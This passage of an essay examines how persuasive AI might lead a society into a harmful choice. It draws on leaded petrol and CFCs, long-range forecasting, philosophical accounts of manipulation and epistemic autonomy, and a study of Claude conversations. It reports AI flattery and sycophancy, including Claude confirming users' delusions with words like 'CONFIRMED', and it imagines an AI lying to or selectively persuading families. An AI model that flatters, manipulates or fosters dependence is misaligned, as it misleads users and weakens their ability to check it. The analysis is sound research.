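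An option is also worth nothing if it runs out before anyone learns that they need it. If the parliament pays the clerks for ten years and the service fails in the twelfth year, the parliament will have spent $400 million and still have nobody to take over.

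## How well past societies foresaw the costs of accepted improvements

The parliament can time its spending on clerks well only if somebody can foresee the need for them years ahead. Two older products, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), give some idea of how well people foresee such problems. Buyers were pleased with both products, and both did damage around the world. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the work on both.

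### Leaded petrol

Early car engines "knocked" when fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power. *A century of tragedy* (The Conversation, 2021) reports that Midgley's laboratory tried a fuel containing tetraethyl lead in December 1921, and the test engine immediately ran more quietly and powerfully. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) states that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Drivers got better cars, and Midgley calculated the company could make about $36 million a year.

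Before leaded petrol first went on sale in February 1923, scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale wrote to warn the laboratory, and the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might seriously endanger the public. Midgley replied that his company had considered the problem but had no experimental data. In October 1924, workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive began to hallucinate and turn violent. By Kovarik's count, at least 19 workers died at three plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

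In a speech in April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning from petrol would develop very gradually, and that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He was right: about 90% of American petrol contained lead from 1930 to 1976. But Henderson had also told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among the people nearby. Readers in 1925 would have had trouble knowing that the first forecast was sound and the second was not.

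Kovarik's account suggests several reasons why the warnings did not prevail. The companies claimed they had no alternative to lead, although Midgley himself had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knocking. The Public Health Service had planned to let inventors present rival additives at a conference in May 1925, but it dropped those presentations and ended the conference after one day. A committee of six medical experts then had about seven months to judge a danger that might take decades to appear. The committee reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use and longer exposure might do more harm and asked for the research to continue.

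The research continued, but the industry paid for most of it. For about 40 years the leading expert was Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive, who taught that lead was harmless below a certain level in the blood. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the 1920s controversy, adds that officials and scientists came under pressure to minimise the hazards. People eventually forgot the controversy. When lawsuits over a ban began in 1974, none of the lawyers knew about the earlier dispute. The New York Times called Chicago's 1984 ban the first of its kind, although it had reported on similar bans 60 years earlier.

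By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. Kovarik dates the end of US sales of leaded gasoline to 1986, though it was not completely banned for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, leaded gasoline lowered the intelligence of millions of children and caused millions of adults to die early from heart and kidney disease. The critics of 1925 had mostly worried about poisoning that a doctor could recognise, so even they probably underestimated the harm.

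### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s contained gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family in its sleep. CFCs, which Midgley's team developed from 1928, were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1930 he demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Unlike his misleading 1924 demonstration, when he poured the lead additive over his hands for reporters, this one was honest, because CFCs were safe in a kitchen. Manufacturers went on to use them in air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

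CFCs were considered safe because they react with hardly anything near the ground, but this also lets them survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they do harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light there breaks the molecule and releases a chlorine atom, which takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone. The chlorine then gives up that oxygen atom and can react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

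Many companies disputed the finding, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which the models of the time hadn't predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required an almost complete phase-out.

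| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning of the harm | 1922 | 1974 |
| First lasting national limits in the US | 1970s | 1978 |
| Phase-out in the US | 1996 | 1996 |
| Phase-out worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes CFCs as a repeat of the error made with lead, which was to adopt a promising technology without regard for its consequences. That seems unfair to the people who adopted CFCs, because a careful regulator in 1930 would have tested whether the chemicals were flammable or toxic, and CFCs would have passed.

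### Which failure persuasive AI would make worse

Nobody recognised the harm from CFCs for over 40 years, whereas some people foresaw much of the harm from leaded petrol at the start but couldn't get anyone to act for long. A persuasive AI would mainly worsen failures like the one over leaded petrol, because it can't argue people out of a worry that nobody has had, but it can use the lead companies' methods. The companies told the public that they had no alternative to lead, blamed the workers who died for being careless, and paid for reassuring research. An AI could make such a case cheaply to everyone who asked.

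In 1925, New Yorkers could compare how two newspapers covered leaded gasoline. The Times quoted industry sources 30% more often than the World did, and the World quoted university scientists 50% more often than the Times did. People who put all their questions to one assistant can't make that comparison. However, an honest assistant could have helped the critics a great deal by immediately showing Midgley's 1922 paper to anyone who asked about alternatives to lead.

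AI could also make the first kind of failure worse, though less directly. If it persuaded people to adopt new products faster, more people would be exposed before anyone discovered the harm.

The household service resembles leaded petrol more than CFCs. Any clerk could tell the parliament that a skill disappears once nobody practises it. But the clerks would also be defending their own jobs, so the contractor could easily dismiss the warning.

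### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known general account of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a new technology become clear only when many people use it, and by then businesses and customers have an interest in keeping it.

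Neither product fits this account completely. Leaded petrol was easy to stop in 1925, when three American authorities had already banned it, and people foresaw the need to. CFCs fit the first half of the account well, but governments agreed to restrict them within 13 years of the discovery that they were harmful.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but often milder than it sounds, because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Regulators can know what a new engine's smoke will do without understanding the engine. The paper adds that risks with a newly discovered mechanism have usually taken longer to control. Lead and CFCs are an exception, since lead took longer to control even though doctors had known for centuries that it was poisonous. The difference may be that one company's scientists dominated research on lead, while many independent groups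 could check the ozone finding. The makers of CFCs could also hope to sell the substitutes. Two cases can't show which of these mattered most, but they do show that knowing about a harm isn't enough to bring it under control.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Historians know what happened, so they can easily credit people who turned out to be right with more foresight than they had. Written forecasts that gave probabilities and were later scored are better evidence, but very few cover long periods.

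Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most had no strong incentive to be accurate. The studies also usually lacked a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. The Good Judgment Project, a large and much better designed study, mostly asked about events one to six months away.

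The main exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023). They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, the researchers could score all the forecasts.

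Each forecast's score is the squared gap between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, experts were clearly more accurate, averaging 0.034 to non-experts' 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, so expertise made no detectable difference. Accuracy also got worse with time, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for weapons.

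Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose fairly easy questions and that participants spent only about a minute on each country. The study shows that some long-range foresight is possible, but that experts on a subject may be no better than others at predicting it.

The participants also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who put the five-year risk at 10% or more gave lower long-run estimates than this formula implies. They may have expected the risk to fall, but a parliament that underestimated cumulative risk in the same way would worry too little about a service it meant to keep for decades.

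A good score can also depend on luck. In 1997 the experts on nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no such attack happened, and they would have scored worse if one had.

The study also didn't test the hardest part of foresight, which is thinking of the right questions, because the researchers supplied them. In 1930, nobody could have forecast the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer, because nobody would have thought to ask about it.

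### Whether AI can see further

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

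The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Still, AI has roughly caught up with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

That skill may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead, partly because bots can get less practice at them. Developers can have a bot practice on past events by showing it only the information available beforehand, scoring its forecast, adjusting the bot and trying again. The cup's questions cover about four months, so a 25-year period has room for 75 rounds of them but only one round of 25-year questions.

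Much of AI's advantage also comes from finding information quickly. One company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. This helps a great deal when the answer is a few weeks away, but few documents from 2026 contain such clues about 2050. A forecaster at another AI company told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

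A parliament also needs to forecast what difference the household service would make, by comparing a future with the service to one without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tested AI about a year earlier, it was significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The researchers are now studying cause and effect with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which is a reason to doubt forecasts about a country that depends on it.

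Researchers could test AI's long-range foresight by training a model only on text from before 1923 and asking it what might go wrong with leaded petrol and CFCs. The model should do well on lead, because medical books already described its dangers. If it also suggested that a very stable gas might damage the upper atmosphere, that would be strong evidence that AI can notice harms people miss. The test would be hard to run because old text is scarce and any later knowledge that slipped in would spoil the result.

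Even excellent forecasts might not have stopped leaded petrol, because the country had a good one in 1925 and ignored it. An AI with a published record of accuracy would be harder to ignore than Henderson was. But that record would come mostly from short-range questions, so people might trust the AI's long-range answers too much. The company selling the household service might also own the forecaster that everyone consulted about it. The country would then be relying on a forecaster with a financial interest in the answer, as it did with Kehoe.

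### The false alarms that people forget

Lead and CFCs are famous because they did so much harm. People rarely discuss feared disasters that never happened, so past warnings look more reliable than they were.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that a modified organism might escape from a laboratory and spread catastrophically. They paused the research, assessed the risk and resumed work under stricter safety rules. No catastrophe followed, and drug companies now use the technique to make insulin. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that this could have been good management or a dangerous gamble that happened to turn out well, though the danger may never have existed.

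Studying only disasters can make warnings look more reliable than they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose that experts warn about 200 of 1,000 new technologies, and that 20 of those 200 do serious harm, along with 5 of the other 800. A historian who studies only the 25 disasters will find that experts warned about 80% of them. Yet 90% of the warnings were false alarms, and a country that banned everything experts warned about would have lost 180 harmless technologies to avoid 20 harmful ones.

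The record can also make people too relaxed. A historian writing in 1970 would probably have listed CFCs among the harmless inventions, and some products that everyone now considers safe may have undiscovered costs. So we can't estimate from famous cases how often accepted improvements go wrong. The biologists' pause is still a useful example because it shows that people can take a warning seriously without giving up the technology.

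## When AI influence violates epistemic autonomy

The biologists were able to pause their research because they could judge the danger for themselves. People can lose that ability while living well. Families in the invented country might sign up for the household service because of what an AI told them, enjoy it for years and say they would choose it again. It isn't obvious that the AI has wronged them. Philosophers who write about manipulation would ask how the AI influenced the families, while those who write about epistemic autonomy would ask whether the families can still form and check their own beliefs.

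### Three ways to win over a family

Suppose an AI could get a family to accept the service in one of three ways. It could lie that the government will keep trained clerks in reserve, when the contractor knows it won't. It could make only true statements, dozens of them, about the hours and money that other families have saved, and never mention the clerks. Or it could give the family correct advice about taxes and benefits for ten years, until nobody at home reads the explanations or can tell a good decision from a bad one.

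The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement would if such advertisements worked. Taken strictly, this account covers none of the three cases, since even the family that hears the lie reasons well from a false premise. Some philosophers loosen the account to include every non-rational influence, but then it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and a job applicant's good suit. Massimo Renzo offers a more promising version, in which the manipulator exploits people's reasoning to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. This fits the lie and probably the one-sided facts.

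The second group treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of certain standards. A false belief falls short, and so does attention that dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The lie clearly qualifies as manipulation, and the one-sided facts do too, because they draw the family's attention to the $1,200 a year and away from the clerks.

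Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether to judge manipulation by the influencer's own beliefs or by the facts. If the AI sincerely thinks the clerks don't matter, it isn't manipulating anyone by the first standard, but it may be by the second. The account doesn't apply to the ten years of good advice, because the family believed nothing false.

Accounts in the third group define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. This definition doesn't cover the lie or the one-sided facts. It would cover the third case only if someone used the difficulty of leaving the service to keep families compliant. Most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation.

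*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) proposes a fourth account, close to the trickery account, which defines manipulation as hidden influence: someone intentionally and covertly affects another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This explains why people feel played when they discover they were manipulated, unlike people who give in to a threat, who knew about it all along.

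The lie fits this account well. The one-sided facts fit if the family takes them for a fair summary and the AI's controllers are counting on that. They don't fit if the AI says that it works for the contractor and is presenting only one side, even though they might persuade the family just as much.

| Account | A lie | True but one-sided facts | Good advice that creates dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
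| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | Misses it | Misses them | Misses it |
| Trickery | Fits | Fits if they mislead | Misses it |
| Pressure | Misses it | Misses them | Fits only if someone exploits the cost of leaving |
| Hidden influence | Fits | Fits if someone conceals the selection | Misses it |

None of the accounts works well for the case in the last column. The advice was sound, the family knew where it came from, and nobody set out to make them helpless, so if something has gone wrong, it probably isn't manipulation.

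### Influence without a manipulator

The accounts also fit poorly with cases in which people see exactly what is happening. The philosopher Joel Rudinow imagined a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated her without changing her beliefs. The political scientist William Riker called such tactics "structuring the world so you can win". A farmer in the invented country who distrusts the service but has to enrol because his local office has closed is in the psychiatrist's position.

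Intent raises a different problem. Suppose the contractor's software tests thousands of enrolment pages and keeps whichever one signs up the most families. Anyone might call that page manipulative if a person had designed it. But Susser and colleagues' definition requires intent, so the page doesn't seem to qualify as manipulative unless the software designers' intentions count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses, including dropping the requirement or saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense.

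Michael Klenk proposes that a manipulator carelessly influences people, without regard for whether its method shows them good reasons. This definition fits steering that nobody directs. However, it also counts many ordinary advertisers as manipulators, which will bother anyone who wants the word to describe something unusual.

### When the manipulation does people good

Suppose the lie about the clerks gets a family to accept a service that improves their lives. Susser and colleagues would say the lie still harmed the family, because manipulation damages the process of deciding even when the decision turns out well. They compare the target to someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and wakes up to find it gone. That person would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues accept that a large benefit can outweigh this harm, as when manipulating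 someone is the only way to save their life.

The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. Manipulated people still make their own choices, she argues, and a sensible person wouldn't want a life free of manipulation, because falling in love often involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a direct reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On this view, researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume that it does.

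The demand for tests is reasonable. But Buss's first argument doesn't prove enough about the lie, because people may reason well from false information and still not get what they wanted. A family that wants trained clerks in reserve, and enrols because it believes it will get them, has chosen something it can't have.

One rough test is to tell the family how the AI won it over and ask whether it still stands by its choice. Some families would be furious about the lie, while others would say they'd have enrolled anyway. The one-sided facts would probably divide families too, mostly by how much they cared about the clerks once they heard of them. Almost every family would approve of the ten years of good advice. But the test depends on the family's own judgement, which ten years of not needing it may have weakened.

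### Thinking for oneself and trusting well

Whether that family has lost its epistemic autonomy depends on what the term means. On one view, it means thinking for oneself. *Why think for yourself* quotes the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, who describes an autonomous person as someone who decides on the basis of reasons she has, understands why they matter and could explain how they bear on the question. By this standard, a family that accepts correct advice without understanding the explanation lacks autonomy from the first day.

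The standard is hard to live by. Few people could explain why their local bridge is safe or how their antibiotics work. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* warns that someone who relied only on their own intellect would end up with crude, untested beliefs, and concludes that autonomy can't be the same as intellectual independence.

On the other view, which Zagzebski defends in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, autonomy means governing one's trust well. Her argument begins with the trust that people place in their own minds, which they can't avoid because they have to use their thinking to check it. Other people have the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent to trust one's own and never theirs. Some of them are better placed to find the truth on a given subject, and a person who is careful about what she believes will see this and defer to them. Zagzebski therefore holds that autonomy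 requires this kind of deference, and she extends it even to morality and religion. According to Baril's review of the book, she argues entirely from the standpoint of a reflective person asking how to get beliefs that she will accept on reflection.

Zagzebski also holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question, not just be added to them. The earlier figures for the household service show why someone might accept this seemingly extreme view. The family is right 70% of the time, the service 95% of the time, and they disagree on about 32% of questions. If the family always defers, it is right 95% of the time. Suppose it instead overrules the service on the quarter of their disagreements it feels strongly about, and those cases amount to a random sample. Its accuracy then falls to about 89%, which is about six fewer correct answers per hundred.

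The calculation works only because the family knows the 95% figure. Deference, on Zagzebski's account, depends on judging that the authority is more likely to be right, and the family needs evidence for that judgement. In the first year it has plenty, because it used to fill in the forms itself and can recognise a bad answer. By the twelfth year it trusts the service out of habit and would struggle to notice if the 95% had become 80%. Someone who values thinking for oneself objects to the arrangement from the start, but a follower of Zagzebski should also object by then, because the family's trust no longer responds to evidence.

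Philosophers haven't settled why epistemic autonomy is valuable. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* calls the epistemic value of this autonomy "far more contentious and obscure" than the importance of moral or political autonomy. If epistemic autonomy is valuable only because it helps people get things right, people with an adviser that was always right would have no reason to regret losing it.

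### The Whispering Earring

"The Whispering Earring" (Scott Alexander, *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, 2012) is a short story about such an adviser, a topaz earring that whispers advice to its wearer. It first whispers that the wearer would be better off taking it off. If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it, and from then on its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone. The earring has no goals of its own and recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, including a lazy day in bed. In the story, records survive of 274 wearers, none of whom ever regretted following its advice.

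At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends what to have for breakfast, and eventually it signals individual muscle movements, which the wearer carries out by reflex. Wearers end up rich and loved, with large families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the parts of the brain used for thinking have wasted away. A visiting sage questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it up where nobody can reach it.

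The earring doesn't lie, apply pressure or hide what it is doing, so the four accounts of manipulation give little reason to object to it. It clearly fails Goldberg's standard. Zagzebski's view seems at first to support deferring to it, since the earring is never wrong. But it has told the wearer to take it off, so anyone who really defers to its authority has to remove it. All 274 wearers first rejected that advice, then obeyed the earring in everything else.

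Some readers see nothing wrong with the wearers' lives. One commenter asked why it matters who is living such a life, as long as someone is. Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived much the same life, only better. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* defends the wearers' lives more fully, pointing out that the earring serves the wearer's own good and arguing that a sufficiently accurate model of a person could be that person in most or all of the ways that matter. Whether it could is another question about personal identity, like the one about copied minds, and the wearers' happiness doesn't settle it.

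Another commenter complained that the ruined brains make the earring too obviously evil. He imagined glasses with a dial that makes good choices more attractive, so that salad tastes amazing and dishonest salesmen look dishonest. People would choose each turn of the dial and feel more in charge every time. AI advice seems closer to the glasses, because people adopt it gradually and can point to a real improvement at each step. A third reader asked whether someone would learn faster with or without the earring, and the same question is worth asking about an AI tutor.

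In the story, the earring is never wrong, so its wearers suffer no practical harm from losing the ability to catch its mistakes. But an AI adviser that people consult for decades will make mistakes, and its owners may change its purpose.

### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far people already defer to AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Other AI models read and rated the conversations so that no person had to see them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

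In their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project might wrongly believe that it would destroy only scrubland. They might know it would destroy a forest, but gradually adopt someone else's view of how much forests matter because they are under pressure. Or they might know about the forest and judge its importance by their own values, but still send the planners an AI-written comment that doesn't reflect their view.

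A conversation rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They rated that potential severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed all moral judgement over to Claude. Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two harms was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000.

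Even at such low rates, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24% chance of encountering severe reality distortion within a year if it occurred at random. It doesn't occur at random, so the risk is much lower for most users and much higher for a few. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A rating of potential doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

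The researchers found signs of actual harm in fewer conversations. In 0.048% of them, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Most of these users showed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because users who regret something have no particular reason to tell the chatbot.

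Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms than to conversations in general. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many had discovered the mistake by then. People seem to dislike the harm once they notice it, but it is hard for them to notice that their own beliefs are false.

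The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in them. Users may also have submitted fewer ratings about simple errors as chatbots made fewer of them, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

These results come from one company's product. The AI raters were imperfect, though on a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. Because the study treated each conversation separately, it couldn't follow one person over months, so it provides little evidence about the slow growth of trust that the trusted-adviser argument depends on.

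### Flattery, dependence and lost skills

When Claude risked distorting someone's picture of reality, it most often did so by reinforcing a false belief they already had. It seldom invented facts. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude endorsed it with words like "CONFIRMED", and they came back with a bigger claim. Hardly any of them tested the idea against reality.

Flattery is a poor way to lead a population to one particular choice, because it pushes each person further in the direction they were already going. It could still make people easier to lead later, if years of hearing that their instincts are excellent cause them to lose the habit of asking anyone else.

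Users' approval matters because companies often use such judgements to train a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, and then reward a chatbot for producing those answers. To test whether this encourages disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best one. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers in general. This is better than the users' own ratings would suggest, but it means that ordinary training of this kind won't remove the problem by itself.

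Some users also showed dependence, for example by asking Claude whether to shower or eat first, or by worrying about reaching their message limit. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no human support or had rejected it. Signs of harm were more common when users were dependent, distressed or emotionally attached. But people in a crisis have good reasons to look for help, and at three in the morning a chatbot may be the only help available. The study can't show how many users were dependent because of Claude and how many turned to Claude because they were already struggling.

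Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always a loss of autonomy. Sailors who use satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars still know where they are and where they want to go. Losing a skill reduces autonomy when people need that skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. A family can forget how to fill in a tax form without losing autonomy, but it still needs to be able to tell when the service has wrongly refused a claim.

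By this test, the clinicians who became worse at spotting tumours after using AI lost a little of the second kind of skill, because they need to spot tumours themselves to notice when the AI is wrong. People can also stop checking long before they forget how, as in the experiment where they corrected an AI less often when doing so took extra effort. This is more hopeful, because it is easier to reduce the effort of checking than to rebuild a lost skill.

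### The case that AI can improve people's judgement

So far the comparison has been with a person who thinks carefully and alone, but few people make important decisions that way. They ask a brother-in-law or give in to a salesman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists everyday manipulation tactics that include threatening to sulk and making someone doubt her own judgement. A clerk in the old tax office could pressure a nervous family just by sighing when they asked a question twice. An AI can explain the same rule repeatedly without showing impatience, so the family may understand it better.

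AI persuasion also relies heavily on information, at least in experiments. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that AI out-persuades people mainly by making more factual claims, its method is one that philosophers have usually considered respectable. Costello and colleagues' AI talked some people out of a conspiracy theory, and they presumably ended up with more accurate views. An honest AI that lays out both sides of a question and asks people what they care about could leave them better able to decide than a newspaper or a friend would.

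People can also use concern for autonomy to overrule others. *Phishing for Phools*, by Akerlof and Shiller, describes many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire suggested that Akerlof and Shiller call these practices manipulative because they find the customers' choices irrational. Critics who decide that families must have been manipulated because they enrolled in the household service are treating disagreement as evidence of a defect.

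These are good reasons not to count all AI influence as an attack on autonomy, but they are weaker evidence that judgement improves. Costello and colleagues' AI was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them, which suggests that the conversations hadn't made people better at recognising a bad argument. Someone whose judgement had improved should be able to do new things after the conversation, such as give the best argument for the other side or spot a false claim on a related subject, and we can't infer either ability from a change of opinion.

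Human persuasion may often use worse methods than AI persuasion, but it comes from many people who want different things. A man misled by a salesman can go home to a sceptical wife. If the family asks one AI about the salesman, the wife's objections and the contract, a single source could influence all three judgments.

### Losing the ability to notice a mistake

A society relies on autonomous people to notice when something has gone wrong. If they stop checking, the society can keep making a mistake it would once have caught. The argument that AI could lead most people into a harmful choice therefore doesn't depend on autonomy being valuable for its own sake.

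In the invented country, suppose the service makes 12 decisions a year for each of the ten million households and gets 5% of them wrong, which is six million errors a year. In the early years, families check one decision in ten and recognise half of the errors they look at, so they catch 300,000 errors and complain about them. By the twelfth year, they check one decision in a thousand and recognise only one in twenty of the errors they look at, because they have forgotten the rules. They now catch 300. The service makes as many errors as before, but complaints have fallen by 99.9%, and a minister would naturally take this as proof that the service has improved.

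The same loss makes the choice harder to reverse. To go back, the country would need people who remember how the old system worked and can explain why others might want it. An adult who has never handled a claim without the service can't easily imagine doing so, and may find the suggestion as odd as giving up running water. Friends who use the same service are unlikely to point out the loss, because they are losing the habit of checking too.

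This could all happen without any manipulation. Every advertisement for the service might have been fair, and every family might have had good reasons at the time to defer to it. A rule against AI deceiving people would cover the lie about the clerks and perhaps the one-sided facts, but it would not address the 300,000 complaints that people stopped making.

A country doesn't need every household to be vigilant, though. Three hundred complaints are enough to uncover a fault if an auditor takes them seriously and knows what a correct decision looks like. By the twelfth year the officials who knew that have retired, and their successors will probably ask the service what a correct decision looks like.

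## Which safeguards could help and how they could be tested

An auditor can do little once the last officials who could check the service's decisions have retired, so a country has to protect itself earlier. It could make AI less persuasive, limit how much of society one AI reaches, search harder for hidden costs before agreeing to a change, or keep the ability to reverse its choice. Each safeguard targets a different premise of the argument that AI could lead most people into a harmful choice.

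### Limits on persuasive power

The simplest rule would require an AI to tell the truth. Developers could train a model to make only claims it can support and have a second model check those claims. Costello and colleagues found that this helps against conspiracy theories, but it helps much less against the household service, whose promoters don't need to lie.

A stricter rule would also make an AI mention important drawbacks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, already ruled out manipulation at scale and undermining human autonomy. A revision in October 2026, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, goes further. It says a model should consider how users might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately", but leave the decision to them. OpenAI says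 its models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Even a model that followed this perfectly might not mention the clerks to a family, because one family's enrolment has almost no effect on whether the offices stay open. A warning about them would be useful to the parliament, which decides for everyone, but the model can only give it if it has identified the downside itself.

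Developers could also stop rewarding models for changing people's minds. This would block the method that made a small, openly available model considerably more persuasive in the UK study of 19 models. But anyone can download such a model and train it in private. Companies also reward models for winning users' approval or sign-ups, which may teach them to persuade even if nobody describes the training that way. A better rule might require developers to measure how persuasive a model is before and after each stage of training, whatever the training is for.

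### The developers' own thresholds

Some companies publish safety frameworks, which are plans for what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its plan in September 2025. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely.

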